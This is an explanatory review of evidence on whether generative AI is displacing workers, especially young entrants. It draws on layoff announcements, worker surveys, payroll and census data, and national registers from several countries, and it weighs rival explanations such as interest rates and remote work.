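The numbers in most headlines come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a company that helps laid-off staff find new jobs and counts the job cuts American employers announce each month. The latest *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) records 75,321 announced cuts in November 2026, 71 percent more than in October and the most for any November since 2022. But employers announced 692,510 cuts from January through November, 41 percent fewer than in the same months of 2025.

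The firm also records the reasons employers give. The Chinese financial news site CFi.CN reports the firm's AI tally for November in *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026).

| | Cuts that employers attribute to AI | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, whole year | 55,000 | 4.5% |
| 2026, January to November | 142,393 | 21% |
| November 2026 alone | 20,992 | 28% |

The 2025 figures come from Fortune (2026). Over the first eleven months of each year, cuts that employers attributed to AI rose by 160 percent while total announced cuts fell. Government, which had made huge cuts in 2025, accounted for more than half of the overall fall, but announced cuts outside government also fell by more than a fifth. So AI has not visibly added to the total. AI may have caused cuts that replaced others, or employers may be giving a new reason for cuts they would have made anyway.

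The monthly pattern is a reason for caution. November's AI figure was more than 16 times October's, which puts October at about 1,300 cuts, or 3 percent of the total. Employers' use of AI can't have changed that much in a month, but announcements by a few large companies can easily move the count by that amount. By contrast, The Irish Times (2026) reported that AI was the most common reason for cuts in July, for the fifth month in a row.

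Until recently, most of the companies citing AI for job cuts were in technology. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said the companies in November were different, pointing to consumer goods makers and insurers with long-term automation plans (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026). Procter & Gamble, for instance, plans to cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. A company with four years to shrink could achieve much of the reduction by not replacing people who leave, so some of these announced cuts may turn out to be jobs not offered.

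Many economists suspect that employers blame AI for layoffs that have other causes, a practice known as "AI washing". The consultancy Oxford Economics argued in January 2026 that some firms were presenting layoffs as good news when the real cause was something like past over-hiring. According to Fortune's account of the argument, investors would rather hear that a company is adopting AI than that it hired too many people. HCAMag's *US firms accused of ‘AI‑washing’ job cuts* reports that employers blamed AI for more than 54,000 cuts in 2025 and tariffs for fewer than 8,000, which economists found hard to believe in a year of large tariff increases. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told an interviewer in February that there was some AI washing and also some real displacement, Fortune reported.

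Some employers cut staff because they expect AI to do the work later. Forrester, a market research firm, counts this as AI washing too, but it is different from lying about the reason. The workers have lost their jobs because of AI, or at least a forecast about it. These cuts don't quite meet the definition of displacement used here, since AI isn't doing the workers' tasks yet, and the employer may have to rehire if the forecast proves wrong.

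The count could also be too low. Small firms rarely announce layoffs, and a firm that stops recruiting has nothing to announce. Employers worried about public hostility to AI also have a reason to describe AI-related layoffs as restructuring. Taken at face value, the 2026 figure is less than 0.1 percent of the roughly 160 million US payroll jobs. *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026) reports that economists at Goldman Sachs concluded in November that an AI-driven layoff wave had yet to appear. The economists expect low hiring and low firing to continue through 2027, and AI displacement to have more effect after that.

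### Asking workers

Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross in Massachusetts, asked workers directly. The pollster YouGov put his questions to 1,250 employed Americans between 30 July and 4 August 2026. About 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and 95 percent said they had not (Dixon 2026, *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now*). Gains were more common, with roughly 6 percent saying they had found a kind of job that didn't exist before AI and 9 percent saying they had won a promotion they connected with it.

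Applied to everyone in work in the United States, three percent comes to nearly five million lost jobs, more than twenty times the 214,218 that employers have attributed to AI since 2023. Both figures could be wrong. Announcements miss most small layoffs, and workers often can't know why they lost a job. A dismissed copywriter may blame ChatGPT when the employer had simply lost a client, and another may never learn that the client left to use ChatGPT.

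The sample is also small for measuring something so rare. Three percent of 1,250 is fewer than 40 people, and sampling error alone gives a range of about 2 to 4 percent. If one respondent in a hundred misread the question or clicked the wrong answer, those mistakes would account for a third of the result. YouGov's respondents also chose to join an online panel, so they may differ from other workers.

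Leaving unemployed people out of Dixon's sample seems to lower its figure only slightly. Verasight's *Few people pin job losses directly on AI* (2025) covers some of the people left out. Among 139 Americans who had lost a job in the previous year, 13 percent thought AI had played a part, 73 percent said it had nothing to do with it and the rest were unsure. With so few respondents, the margin of error is about 10 points. Unemployment was 4.1 percent when Dixon's survey began, so adding the unemployed at Verasight's rate would raise Dixon's figure from 3 percent to about 3.4. Any larger correction would have to come from people who have given up looking for work, and neither survey measures how many there are.

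*The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) found that the average American worker puts the chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20 percent. That is nearly seven times the share of Dixon's respondents who said they had lost a job this way in the previous three and a half years.

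## National surveys and evidence from other countries

The payroll records behind the 19 percent gap come from ADP's clients. Compared with official statistics on American employers, these clients include too many manufacturers and wholesalers and too few shops, hotels and restaurants. Few have under ten employees, and their staff are more likely than other American workers to hold jobs exposed to AI. National surveys can show whether the gap exists beyond these firms, and so can data from the few countries that keep records on every worker.

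### The payroll gap against the Census Bureau's survey

Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their comparison using data from the American Community Survey (ACS), which the Census Bureau sends to about 3.5 million addresses a year. Their ACS data stop at 2024, so they averaged the monthly payroll figures by year and measured the change from 2022 to 2024 in both sources. The table shows the percentage-point gap in the youngest workers' employment growth between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI.

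| Sector | Payroll records | ACS | 95 percent interval for the ACS |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sectors | −13.2 | −2.2 | −5.5 to +1.1 |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 | −21.3 | −35.3 to −7.2 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 | +10.4 to +38.6 |

The overall gap in the survey is a sixth of the gap in the payroll records. Sampling error can't explain the difference, since the payroll estimate of −13.2 lies far outside the survey's interval. Differences in the workers each source covers can't explain it either, because the gap was 1.9 points when the team limited the survey to full-time civilian employees to match the payroll sample.

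The survey and payroll data agree closely in professional, information and financial services, which include many of the office jobs where people use AI most. This is the survey's best support for the payroll findings, although the interval is wide enough to include gaps of both 7 and 35 points. The two sources contradict each other in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing much faster in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed.

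Part of that contradiction may come from the survey's weights. Each ACS respondent represents about a hundred other people, and the Census Bureau sets the exact number so that the totals match its population estimates. For 2024, the Bureau changed how it estimates immigration, which altered the weights substantially. It advised users to compare percentages and averages across years where possible and to avoid comparing totals, but the payroll study compares totals. A group of occupations can therefore seem to grow or shrink between 2022 and 2024 only because each respondent in it now represents more or fewer people.

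When Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted respondents without applying the survey weights, the overall gap widened from 2.2 to 4.7 points. The odd lead of exposed jobs in education, health and public administration shrank by 13 points, to about 11. Even this larger overall gap in the 2024 national data was little more than a third of the payroll gap.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also suggest that young people may have moved to small firms that the survey covers but that aren't ADP clients. They conclude that the size of the gap seems specific to their sample while its direction holds more widely, and they warn against extrapolating the size to the whole economy. On this measure, the payroll gap has grown since 2024, to about 20 points by mid-2026, and the ACS comparison can't show whether the national gap grew too.

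### Why small groups give noisy answers

The monthly Current Population Survey (CPS) covers roughly 60,000 households, far fewer than the ACS. People aged 22 to 25 are about one in fifteen American adults, so a month's sample includes a few thousand of them, of whom perhaps 500 work in any given fifth of occupations.

In a random sample, a count of N people has a standard error of about 1/√N as a share of the count, or 4.5 percent for 500 people. Comparing the growth of two groups between two dates takes four such counts, so the standard error of the comparison is about 2/√N, or 9 percent. The 95 percent interval then extends about 18 points either way, which is the size of the payroll gap between the most and least exposed fifths. A survey with groups of 500 would miss a true gap of that size about half the time. To reach the ACS's overall margin of 3 points, each group would need about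 14,000 people.

Averaging several months of the CPS reduces the noise, but by less than the number of interviews suggests, because the survey returns to the same households. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried their analysis on the CPS and found it very noisy for narrow groups. Most researchers who use the survey therefore study workers of all ages together, or measure unemployment instead of employment. Both choices make the estimates more precise but make it harder to detect a problem confined to new entrants.

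### Exposed workers in the monthly survey

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, has tracked AI and jobs in the CPS since 2025. One of its measures is how quickly the mix of occupations is changing. Suppose an economy goes from 40 office workers, 35 carers and 25 builders to 36, 38 and 26 over some years. Ignoring their signs, the changes add up to 8. Half of that is 4, so at least 4 percent of workers would have had to switch occupation to produce the new mix.

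The Yale lab's first findings, reposted in beSpacific's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), were that the mix of occupations was changing somewhat faster than in the past and that this had begun before AI spread through workplaces. A review for Brookings finds the pace similar to that in the years after computers reached the market in 1984 and the internet in 1996. By June 2026 the lab still saw no link between AI use and changes in employment or unemployment, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*, though the mix had shifted a little more sharply in the months after AI's launch than after those earlier technologies. A follow-up study by the lab, summarised by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, allowed for underlying differences between exposed and unexposed occupations and reached the same conclusion.

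These results are good evidence against large losses across the whole workforce. They provide very little evidence about young people, because workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed jobs are too small a share of all employees to have much effect on a measure of the overall occupational mix.

Chandar, who co-wrote the payroll study, also tracked employment in exposed jobs in a separate 2025 study and found no widespread decline. The lack of a general decline and the large gap for young workers are compatible for the same reason.

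Studies disagree about whether unemployment has risen more or less in occupations more exposed to AI. Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025), of the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington research organisation, found in the CPS that it had risen less for workers in more exposed occupations, and Brookings notes that the broad result held when they used other exposure scores. The Stanford figures quoted earlier show hardly any difference between the most and least exposed fifths. But *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak 2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland in November, found that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among young workers.

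Kaymak traces the rise to people taking longer to find a new job, with no faster flow of workers out of their old ones. A simple formula shows how that can raise unemployment without any extra layoffs. If a share s of workers lose or leave a job for unemployment each month, and a share f of the unemployed find one, the unemployment rate settles at

u = s / (s + f)

With a job-loss rate of 1 percent and a job-finding rate of 25 percent, unemployment is 3.8 percent. If the job-finding rate drops to 20 percent, unemployment rises to 4.8 percent, even though the same share of workers lose their jobs.

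This fits the fall in hiring in the payroll and Census records, but some details differ. The Dallas Fed economists attributed the drop in young people's employment mainly to fewer people entering work from outside the labour force, rather than to unemployed people having more trouble finding jobs. Kaymak's commentary is more recent, and the job market for exposed workers may have worsened since the earlier studies. The choice of exposure score could also matter, since Yin and Ogut showed that it can reverse the sign of an estimate.

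Massenkoff and McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment in exposed occupations but slower hiring of people aged 22 to 25, according to *AI Slows Youth Hiring Without Increasing Overall Unemployment* (2026). Their exposure measure combines the 2023 ratings with Claude use. One reason both findings can be true is that the survey assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, and a graduate who has never worked has no last job. Comparisons of unemployment by occupation therefore leave out many of the people whom a hiring freeze would hurt first.

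### The graduates of 2026

One way around this problem is to look at all recent graduates, whatever their occupation. Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, had said he feared that the graduates of 2026 would face their highest unemployment rate in years. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) tested such predictions with CPS data for June to August 2026.

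Fairlie and Wu studied people aged 22 to 25 whose highest qualification is a bachelor's degree and who are no longer enrolled. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in the three summer months than in the rest of the year, because a new class of graduates is looking for work, so Fairlie and Wu compared summer 2026 with the previous four summers. They also compared the graduates with older graduates and with young people who have no degree.

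Graduates' unemployment rose in June and started to fall in July and August, as it usually does, and the change relative to either comparison group was not statistically significant. The official rate generally leaves out people who want a job but have not looked for one in the past four weeks. When Fairlie and Wu include these "sidelined" graduates, the unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher, but the increase in 2026 is still not statistically significant.

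How much this rules out depends on the size of the sample. If a summer's data include 3,000 graduates who are working or looking for work, and 8 percent of them are unemployed, the margin of error on the change between two summers is about 1.4 percentage points. It rises to about 2 points when the change is measured against a comparison group of the same size. A one-point increase, which would be serious for the graduates affected, could easily go undetected. The base years are also a problem, as Fairlie and Wu acknowledge. The pandemic was still disrupting the labour market in 2022, and if AI was already reducing hiring in 2024 and 2025, comparing 2026 with those summers would understate its effect.

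*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper published the same month, sorts new graduates by how exposed their college major is to AI. Those with the most exposed majors had initial employment rates 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13 percent lower, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors.

The two findings can both be true. If a fifth of graduates had the most exposed majors, and their employment rate fell by 5 percentage points while other graduates' rate stayed the same, the rate for all graduates would fall by one point. The unemployment rate would rise by less than that, because some of those without work would be back in education or not looking for a job, and the rise would probably be too small to detect in the CPS. The CPS also counts a computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop as employed.

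### Every worker in Sweden

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the ideal data would be frequent records on every worker in the country, including age and occupation. Sweden has such data, but the United States does not. Swedish employers report everyone on their payroll to the tax authority each month, and researchers can link these reports to registers of age, sex and occupation. *Same Storm, Different Boats* (Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues, 2026) uses the linked records to repeat the American within-firm analysis on a whole population.

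The study ranked occupations with an index that links AI systems' scores on standard tests to the abilities each occupation needs, then split them into four equal groups. Writers, statisticians and software developers rank near the top, and roofers, miners and professional athletes near the bottom. As in the American version, the estimates compare the change in employment in the most exposed occupations, here the top quarter, with the change in other jobs at the same employer.

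By the first half of 2025, employment in the most exposed jobs had fallen on this measure by 5.5 percent among people aged 22 to 25 and by 4.9 percent among those aged 26 to 30. Workers aged 31 to 49 were essentially unaffected. Employment of people over 50 rose by 1.3 percent, although this result depends more than the others on how the team measures exposure.

Averaged over the whole period since ChatGPT's release, the fall for the youngest group is only about 1 percent, and the sharp drop did not begin until 2024. In the February 2026 update of the American payroll study, the declines likewise became statistically significant only in 2024. This timing fits the slow spread of AI through workplaces better than a sudden reaction to ChatGPT.

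Because the data cover the whole population, chance plays a small role, and the interval for the 5.5 percent fall runs only from 4.9 to 5.8 percent. But a narrow interval does not account for groups that were already diverging. Lodefalk and colleagues found statistically significant pre-trends in every age group, about as large as the 1 percent average effect. Among workers up to 30, exposed employment had been gaining ground, so extending that trend would make the later fall look larger. When the team reran the analysis as if the event had happened in July 2022, the estimates stayed flat through 2023 and fell only in 2024 and 2025.

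These checks make the 5.5 percent figure more credible than the average, but the data don't show which employers use AI. Sweden's total employment has stayed broadly stable, and the study did not track whether young people who missed out on exposed jobs found others. In a separate analysis of 4.6 million job advertisements, the team links the general fall in vacancies to rising interest rates and finds at most a small extra fall from AI.

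In an article about the study, Lodefalk and colleagues report that the adjustment came almost entirely through hiring. Hires of 22-to-25-year-olds fell substantially, while departures changed by only about a quarter as much. Over the whole period since ChatGPT's release, employment in exposed jobs fell by about 1.6 percent among young women and 0.7 percent among young men. Differences in occupation account for about two fifths of this gap. Women hold 82 percent of payroll administration jobs, for instance, and two thirds of those in customer service and reception. The rest of the gap is uncertain because the less exposed jobs used as the men's comparison group were also shrinking, which would make the men's losses look smaller than they were.

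The economists Antti Kauhanen and Petri Rouvinen found no comparable effect on young Finns, although they also used records on a whole population and a closely related design. To try to explain the difference, Lodefalk and colleagues reweighted their Swedish sample to match Finland's industries and occupations and used the exposure measure that the Finnish study preferred, but the Swedish decline barely changed. They suggest that Finnish firms may use AI less intensively, or that vocational training may lead young Finns into less exposed first jobs, but they have not tested either idea. Danish registers show an age pattern like the American one, although it is unrelated to whether a firm encourages its staff to use AI.

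### Contracts in France

In France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues used administrative records from January 2019 to March 2026 to track people starting and ending permanent contracts, the standard form of secure employment there, in more than 1,500 occupations. The country's central bank, the Banque de France, published their study, *Generative AI*, in October 2026. The researchers had a language model judge how far AI could do each occupation's tasks, taking account of the expertise needed and whether the work requires physical presence or human contact. Translators, journalists and word-processing operators were rated among the most exposed.

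The figures below, from Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, are changes for people aged 21 to 29 since November 2022.

| | Most exposed occupations | Least exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent hires | −28% | −7.5% |
| Permanent contracts ended | −23% | −6% |

The study estimates a shortfall of about 75,000 permanent hires a year in the exposed occupations. For people in their twenties, the fall in hiring differs by almost 21 percentage points between the two groups of occupations, and this gap shrinks with age, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026).

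The 28 percent fall in hires can't be compared directly with the Swedish 5.5 percent, because the two figures measure different things. Suppose a group of 100 young permanent employees used to have 30 hires and 30 departures a year. If both changed as they did in the exposed occupations, the group would now have 21.5 hires and 23.1 departures, a loss of 1.6 people a year. In the least exposed occupations it would lose about 0.5, so the difference in employment is roughly one person in a hundred per year. If the group used to hire 40 people a year, with the extra ten replacing colleagues who turned 30, the difference would be about three in a hundred. The published percentages don't show which case is closer, but in both, a fall in departures offsets most of the fall in hiring.

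Some of the fall in departures may result from the fall in hiring. People are most likely to leave a job in its first months, so an employer who hires fewer people will soon see fewer leave. Fewer departures can also reduce hiring, as they can in the United States. Either way, young people find it harder to get a first job. Employers might also be replacing permanent posts with fixed-term ones, in which case the fall in permanent contracts would overstate the loss of work.

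The Banque de France's *Generative AI* reports that the researchers also matched the contracts to a survey of firms and found no significant difference in total employment between firms reporting intensive AI use and other firms. In a separate central bank survey of about 7,000 French firms in early 2026, Genre and Parpais found that two thirds of those with 20 or more employees used generative AI, mainly in support functions. The firms expected it to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the following three years.

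France's statistics office, Insee (2026), points to computer programming as the clearest case so far. Employment there has fallen over the past two years in both France and the United States, while the value the industry produces has risen. Insee expects young people entering the labour market to bear much of the adjustment.

### Britain, and how the estimates compare

The British evidence comes from online career profiles and job advertisements, since no British register records occupation every month. Bouke Klein Teeselink of King's College London compared firms whose staff were more and less exposed to AI, before and after ChatGPT. Employment at highly exposed firms fell by about 4.5 percent relative to the others, and junior positions fell by nearly 6 percent. Unlike the Swedish study, this one compares whole firms, so a slump in industries with many office workers would look like an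 effect of AI. It also defines young workers by job seniority rather than age, and covers only people who post a profile.

The American and Swedish figures below can be compared because they all measure the change in young people's employment in exposed jobs relative to less exposed ones. The French figures measure hires and departures, and the British ones compare firms, so they don't belong on the same scale.

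| Data | Comparison | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP payroll, firms combined | Most and least exposed fifths | 2022 to 2024 | −13 points |
| American Community Survey | Most and least exposed fifths | 2022 to 2024 | −2 points |
| ADP payroll, within firms, first version | Most and least exposed fifths | To July 2025 | −13% as published (about −11% when converted from logarithms) |
| ADP payroll, within firms, revised | Most and least exposed fifths | To June 2026 | −5%, not significant |
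| Swedish registers, within employers | Most exposed quarter and the rest | To early 2025 | −5.5% |

The Swedish estimate is less than half the 13 percent in the first American version and about the same as the revised within-firm estimate. It compares the most exposed jobs with all the others, including some that are nearly as exposed, so a comparison with only the least exposed jobs would probably have produced a larger estimate. Estimates that compare jobs within the same employer therefore suggest a loss of around 5 percent, or somewhat more. The payroll gap of 13 to 20 points looks high compared with all the other evidence except the ACS figures for professional, information and financial services.

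Age patterns are easier to compare across countries than effect sizes. In AI-exposed jobs, young workers fare worse than older ones in the United States, Sweden, Denmark and France, while Finland shows no such effect. An Irish government report also found that the adjustment had come mainly through hiring and entry, according to Gizmodo's *AI Is Starting to Show an Impact in Early Career Jobs*.

Employment protection, the law on when and how employers may dismiss people, may be one reason why employers adjust mainly by hiring less. Swedish law generally requires employers making redundancies to dismiss the most recent recruits first. This discourages dismissals, and those that do happen fall mostly on the young. Lodefalk and colleagues accept that this could account for part of their age pattern. In France, a permanent employee who has passed the trial period is costly to dismiss, so a publisher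 unsure whether it will need a translator in three years has good reason not to hire one now, even if it has enough work for one.

But job protection can't be the main explanation, because American employers can dismiss most workers at will and they too have adjusted mainly by hiring less. If a quarter of young workers leave every three months, as in the example based on Tucker's Census study, an American firm can shrink quickly without dismissing anyone. Protection may matter more if AI also reduces the need for experienced staff. An American employer could then cut jobs at once, while a Swedish or French one would have to wait for people to leave, so the same fall in demand would show up in American statistics first.

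## Interest rates, remote work and other rival explanations

Getting from "exposed jobs fell behind after ChatGPT" to "AI caused it" takes three premises:

1. Exposed jobs began to fall behind when generative AI arrived, and not before.
2. No other change of those years hit exposed jobs harder than the rest.
3. The pattern of the losses, heavy among the youngest workers and absent among older ones, is one that AI would produce and an ordinary slump would not.

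Economists have challenged the evidence that AI is displacing workers. Most of the argument is about whether something else affected the jobs most exposed to AI at the same time. Those are mostly desk jobs, and between 2020 and 2023 desk jobs went through a hiring boom, a shift to remote work and the steepest rise in interest rates in forty years.

### When the decline began

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct challenge to the first premise. It uses monthly state reports on people drawing unemployment benefits, from January 2015 to October 2025. To calculate what it calls unemployment risk, it divides the number of claimants in each of 22 broad occupation groups by the number of people employed in that group. If a state has 100,000 office workers in jobs and 1,500 former office workers on benefits, the risk is 1.5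 percent.

Exposed occupations normally have a risk 20 to 80 percent lower than unexposed ones. The difference grew during the pandemic, when office staff could work from home, and then shrank quickly from early 2022. In some quarters since 2023 it has disappeared. Risk in the most exposed occupations was therefore rising months before ChatGPT came out, and it levelled off afterwards. The coding assistant GitHub Copilot, which became generally available in June 2022, can't account for the early rise, because office, engineering and legal occupations followed the same path as computing.

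Frank and colleagues then added the Federal Reserve's policy rate to their regression. Without it, the regression shows a large and highly significant worsening for exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release. When they let the effect of exposure vary with the interest rate, the post-ChatGPT term is no longer significant and adds less than 0.001 to the share of variation the model explains. A researcher who dated the shock to November 2022 and ignored interest rates would have attributed the whole change to AI.

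This result is less decisive than it looks because the policy rate was higher in every month after ChatGPT's release than in any earlier month in the data, which makes the effects of interest rates and AI hard to separate. The regression shows that the rise in risk can be explained without AI, but not that interest rates caused it. Benefit claims also leave out most graduates looking for a first job, who account for the gap in the payroll records.

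Frank and colleagues studied graduates using 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. For each graduating class, they compared its share of newly started jobs in the most exposed tenth of occupations with its share of all newly started jobs. If the class of 2022 took 10 percent of all the first jobs that began in a month but only 9 percent of the highly exposed ones, its score would be −10. The classes of 2021 and 2022 scored significantly below the classes of 2013 to 2020 both before and after ChatGPT's release, and neither score moved sharply at the release. The class of 2022 was also under-represented in most of the better-paid jobs, not just in highly exposed work, which suggests a poor market for graduates in general.

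One of their findings seemed to point to AI but did not hold up. Among 2023 and 2024 graduates, those who went into exposed jobs took longer to find work than their classmates, the reverse of the usual pattern. But the profiles end in December 2024, so the team had observed these classes for less time. When it counted only jobs that began within 12 months of graduation, the 2023 graduates in exposed jobs had again found work faster than their classmates.

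Frank and colleagues argue more broadly that no single release date separates a period before AI from a period after it. The length of tasks that AI models can finish in half of their attempts has been doubling since 2019, at first about every seven months and more recently every three, so public awareness jumped in November 2022 but ability did not. Employers also hire according to what they expect AI to do.

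If November 2022 isn't when AI began to matter, then the absence of a break in that month doesn't rule out an effect from AI either, since the effect could have arrived in 2024 or later. But generative AI almost certainly didn't cause the rise in unemployment risk in early 2022, because few employers outside software had any reason to be thinking about it then.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found an early drift in their payroll records. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth between 2018–19 and a peak in mid-2020. It has since fallen about 30 points, returning to its old level by November 2022 and then dropping about 17 points below it. They argue that if the exposed jobs had only been losing their pandemic gains, the fall should have stopped at the old level, but it continued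 for more than three years.

This is good evidence that the gap is more than a correction, but weaker evidence that something new began with ChatGPT. The relative decline was 13 points between mid-2020 and November 2022, or roughly 0.45 points a month, and 17 points between then and June 2026, or about 0.4 points a month. On these averages, it was no faster after ChatGPT than before.

### Interest rates

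The Federal Reserve raised its policy rate by more than 5 percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023 (Axios, *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI*, 2026). In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet attribute most of the payroll study's findings to that rise. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI, but their argument rests on data that others can check. In 238 million American job advertisements, they found that vacancies in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, just as rates began to rise, and fell sharply for the rest of the year.

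Iscenko and Curto Millet also explain why higher interest rates would hit these occupations in particular. About 38 percent of workers in the most exposed fifth are in information, finance, or professional and technical services, compared with less than 2 percent in the least exposed fifth. They regard these industries as the most sensitive to the cost of capital and to uncertainty. Job advertisements for exposed occupations also fell further than others in early 2020, when generative AI can't have been the reason.

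Their best point is that a hiring slowdown shrinks the youngest age group most. Younger colleagues age into the older groups, while the group aged 22 to 25 depends on new recruits. In their example, an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age stops hiring for a year and dismisses nobody. At the end of the year it has 25 percent fewer workers aged 22 to 25, and every other age group is the same size.

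In a milder version of the example, which is closer to what happened, an occupation has 100 workers at each age, hires only 22-year-olds and loses nobody before retirement. It then cuts its yearly hiring from 100 to 80, for whatever reason, and keeps it there.

| Years after the cut | Workers aged 22–25 | Workers aged 26–30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 500 |
| 1 | 380 (−5%) | 500 |
| 2 | 360 (−10%) | 500 |
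| 4 | 320 (−20%) | 500 |
| 5 | 320 (−20%) | 480 (−4%) |

In this example, a single cut in recruitment causes the heaviest losses among the young and a gap that widens for four years. Real occupations hire and lose people at every age, so they would adjust faster and less neatly. The example still weakens the third premise, because any lasting fall in hiring would produce the age pattern that seems to point to AI. It also fits another of Iscenko and Curto Millet's findings, that advertisements for junior and senior posts in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel after the spring of 2022 and the junior ones steadied sooner.

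In February 2026, the Stanford team responded with *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used estimates by the economist Gregor Zens and colleagues of how strongly employment in each occupation responds to interest rates. On these estimates, jobs exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to rates than other jobs. Construction, for instance, responds strongly to rates but has little exposure to AI. In the August 2026 revision of the payroll study, adjusting for rate sensitivity changes the estimated gap between the most and least exposed fifths only from −0.179 to −0.178.

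Iscenko and Curto Millet cite the same work by Zens and colleagues to support their own case, because it found that monetary shocks hit workers in easily automated jobs harder. The two readings can both be right, since the jobs that earlier machines could automate are often not the ones that language models can help with. The estimates by Zens and colleagues also predate 2020 and mainly reflect industries that make goods. Brynjolfsson and colleagues concede that they may be a poor guide to how the interest rate rises of 2022 affected office work. If so, controlling for them would leave the estimated effect of AI unchanged even if interest rates had contributed to it.

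Using Census Bureau records, Tucker found that industries highly exposed to AI were not especially sensitive to unexpected changes in interest rates. Even so, Tucker calculates that such changes through 2023 could account for up to a quarter of the relative decline in early-career employment by mid-2025. For a decline of 12 percent, that is at most 3 percentage points. This estimate is the most useful number in the dispute because it puts a size on the interest-rate effect. Tucker found no sign that the rate changes explain how abruptly hiring fell in the most exposed industries.

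Evidence from other countries doesn't help much to separate the effects of interest rates from those of AI. Sweden's central bank started raising rates about seven months before ChatGPT appeared, almost the same interval as in the United States, so anything that changed in Sweden in 2023 could be a delayed effect of either. The Swedish registers are informative mainly because young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI began to fall sharply in 2024, which is late for an effect of interest rates.

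The later data are the strongest evidence against the interest-rate explanation. American rates peaked in 2023, stayed level and then fell, but the payroll gap kept widening into 2026. Public data show the same trend. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) uses the Census Bureau's hiring statistics to compare young with older workers and exposed with other industries. The young workers' shortfall averaged about 7 percent from early 2023 to mid-2025 and reached about 14 percent in the second half of 2025.

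In the monthly household survey, Meng and Chen found almost nothing before mid-2025 (about −2 percent), then −12 percent from July 2025 to September 2026. The survey result is fragile, though, because it shrinks to −2 percent and is no longer significant when they give every combination of occupation and state equal weight.

As the table of the shrinking intake shows, some widening would occur even if the cause had stopped growing in 2022, but only if the intake stayed low. If high interest rates were keeping it low, lower rates should have started to raise it.

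### Remote work

Jobs that language models can help with are largely jobs that people can do from home. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, measured remote work in each occupation by the share of its job advertisements in 2021–22 that offered at least some home working. Across 683 occupations, this share has a rank correlation of 0.77 with the 2023 AI scores. Software developers and management consultants rank near the top on both measures, and electricians and janitors near the bottom.

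Lambert and Schindler studied 243 million new hires from online résumés and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. They estimated how the junior share of new hires changed after 2022 in occupations more exposed to AI or home working, first analysing each exposure separately and then both together. The joint estimate compares, for example, jobs with similar AI scores but different scope for home working. The figures are in percentage points per standard deviation of exposure and come from comparing occupations within states and regions.

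| | Estimated alone | Estimated together |
|---|---|---|
| Remote-work exposure | −1.69 | −1.42 |
| AI exposure | −1.34 | −0.41 |

Considered separately, exposure to AI and exposure to remote work each appear to be the cause. When both are considered together, remote work keeps most of its effect, while AI loses more than two thirds. Comparing firms gives a similar result, and the finding holds when any one occupation group is left out.

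The explanation they offer is that a beginner is partly an investment. In their model, the value of a junior employee to the firm is

V = (a + λS) / (r + λ + d)

where a is what the junior adds each year after subtracting wages and the time that senior staff spend supervising, λ is the yearly rate at which juniors become senior, S is the value of a senior employee, r is the interest rate and d is the rate at which juniors leave. Suppose S is $100,000, a is $10,000, r is 5 percent, d is 20 percent and λ is 25 percent, so that a junior takes about four years to become senior. Then V is $35,000 / 0.5, or $70,000. If home working slows learning so that λ drops to 20 percent, and extra supervision cuts a to $5,000, V becomes $25,000 / 0.45, or about $56,000.

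Hiring follows these values. If juniors and seniors cost the same to recruit, the junior share of hires is V / (V + S), which falls from 41 to 36 percent. The numbers are invented, but they produce a fall of about the size Lambert and Schindler estimate between a typical trade, such as carpentry, and a typical analytical job, such as financial analysis. As evidence for the mechanism, Lambert and Schindler cite a study in which engineers who sat near their colleagues received 18 percent more feedback on their code, with the largest gains for the youngest.

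They also looked at employers that had advertised remote jobs in 2021–22. After 2022, the junior share of hires fell by about 1 to 1.3 percentage points more at these employers than at others with similar exposure to both technologies. The comparison's main weakness is that they had no similar record of which employers used AI. Their remote-work score measures what employers did, while their AI score is a 2023 forecast of what software might do. Remote work could therefore appear to explain more of the decline because it was measured better, even if it was not the more important cause.

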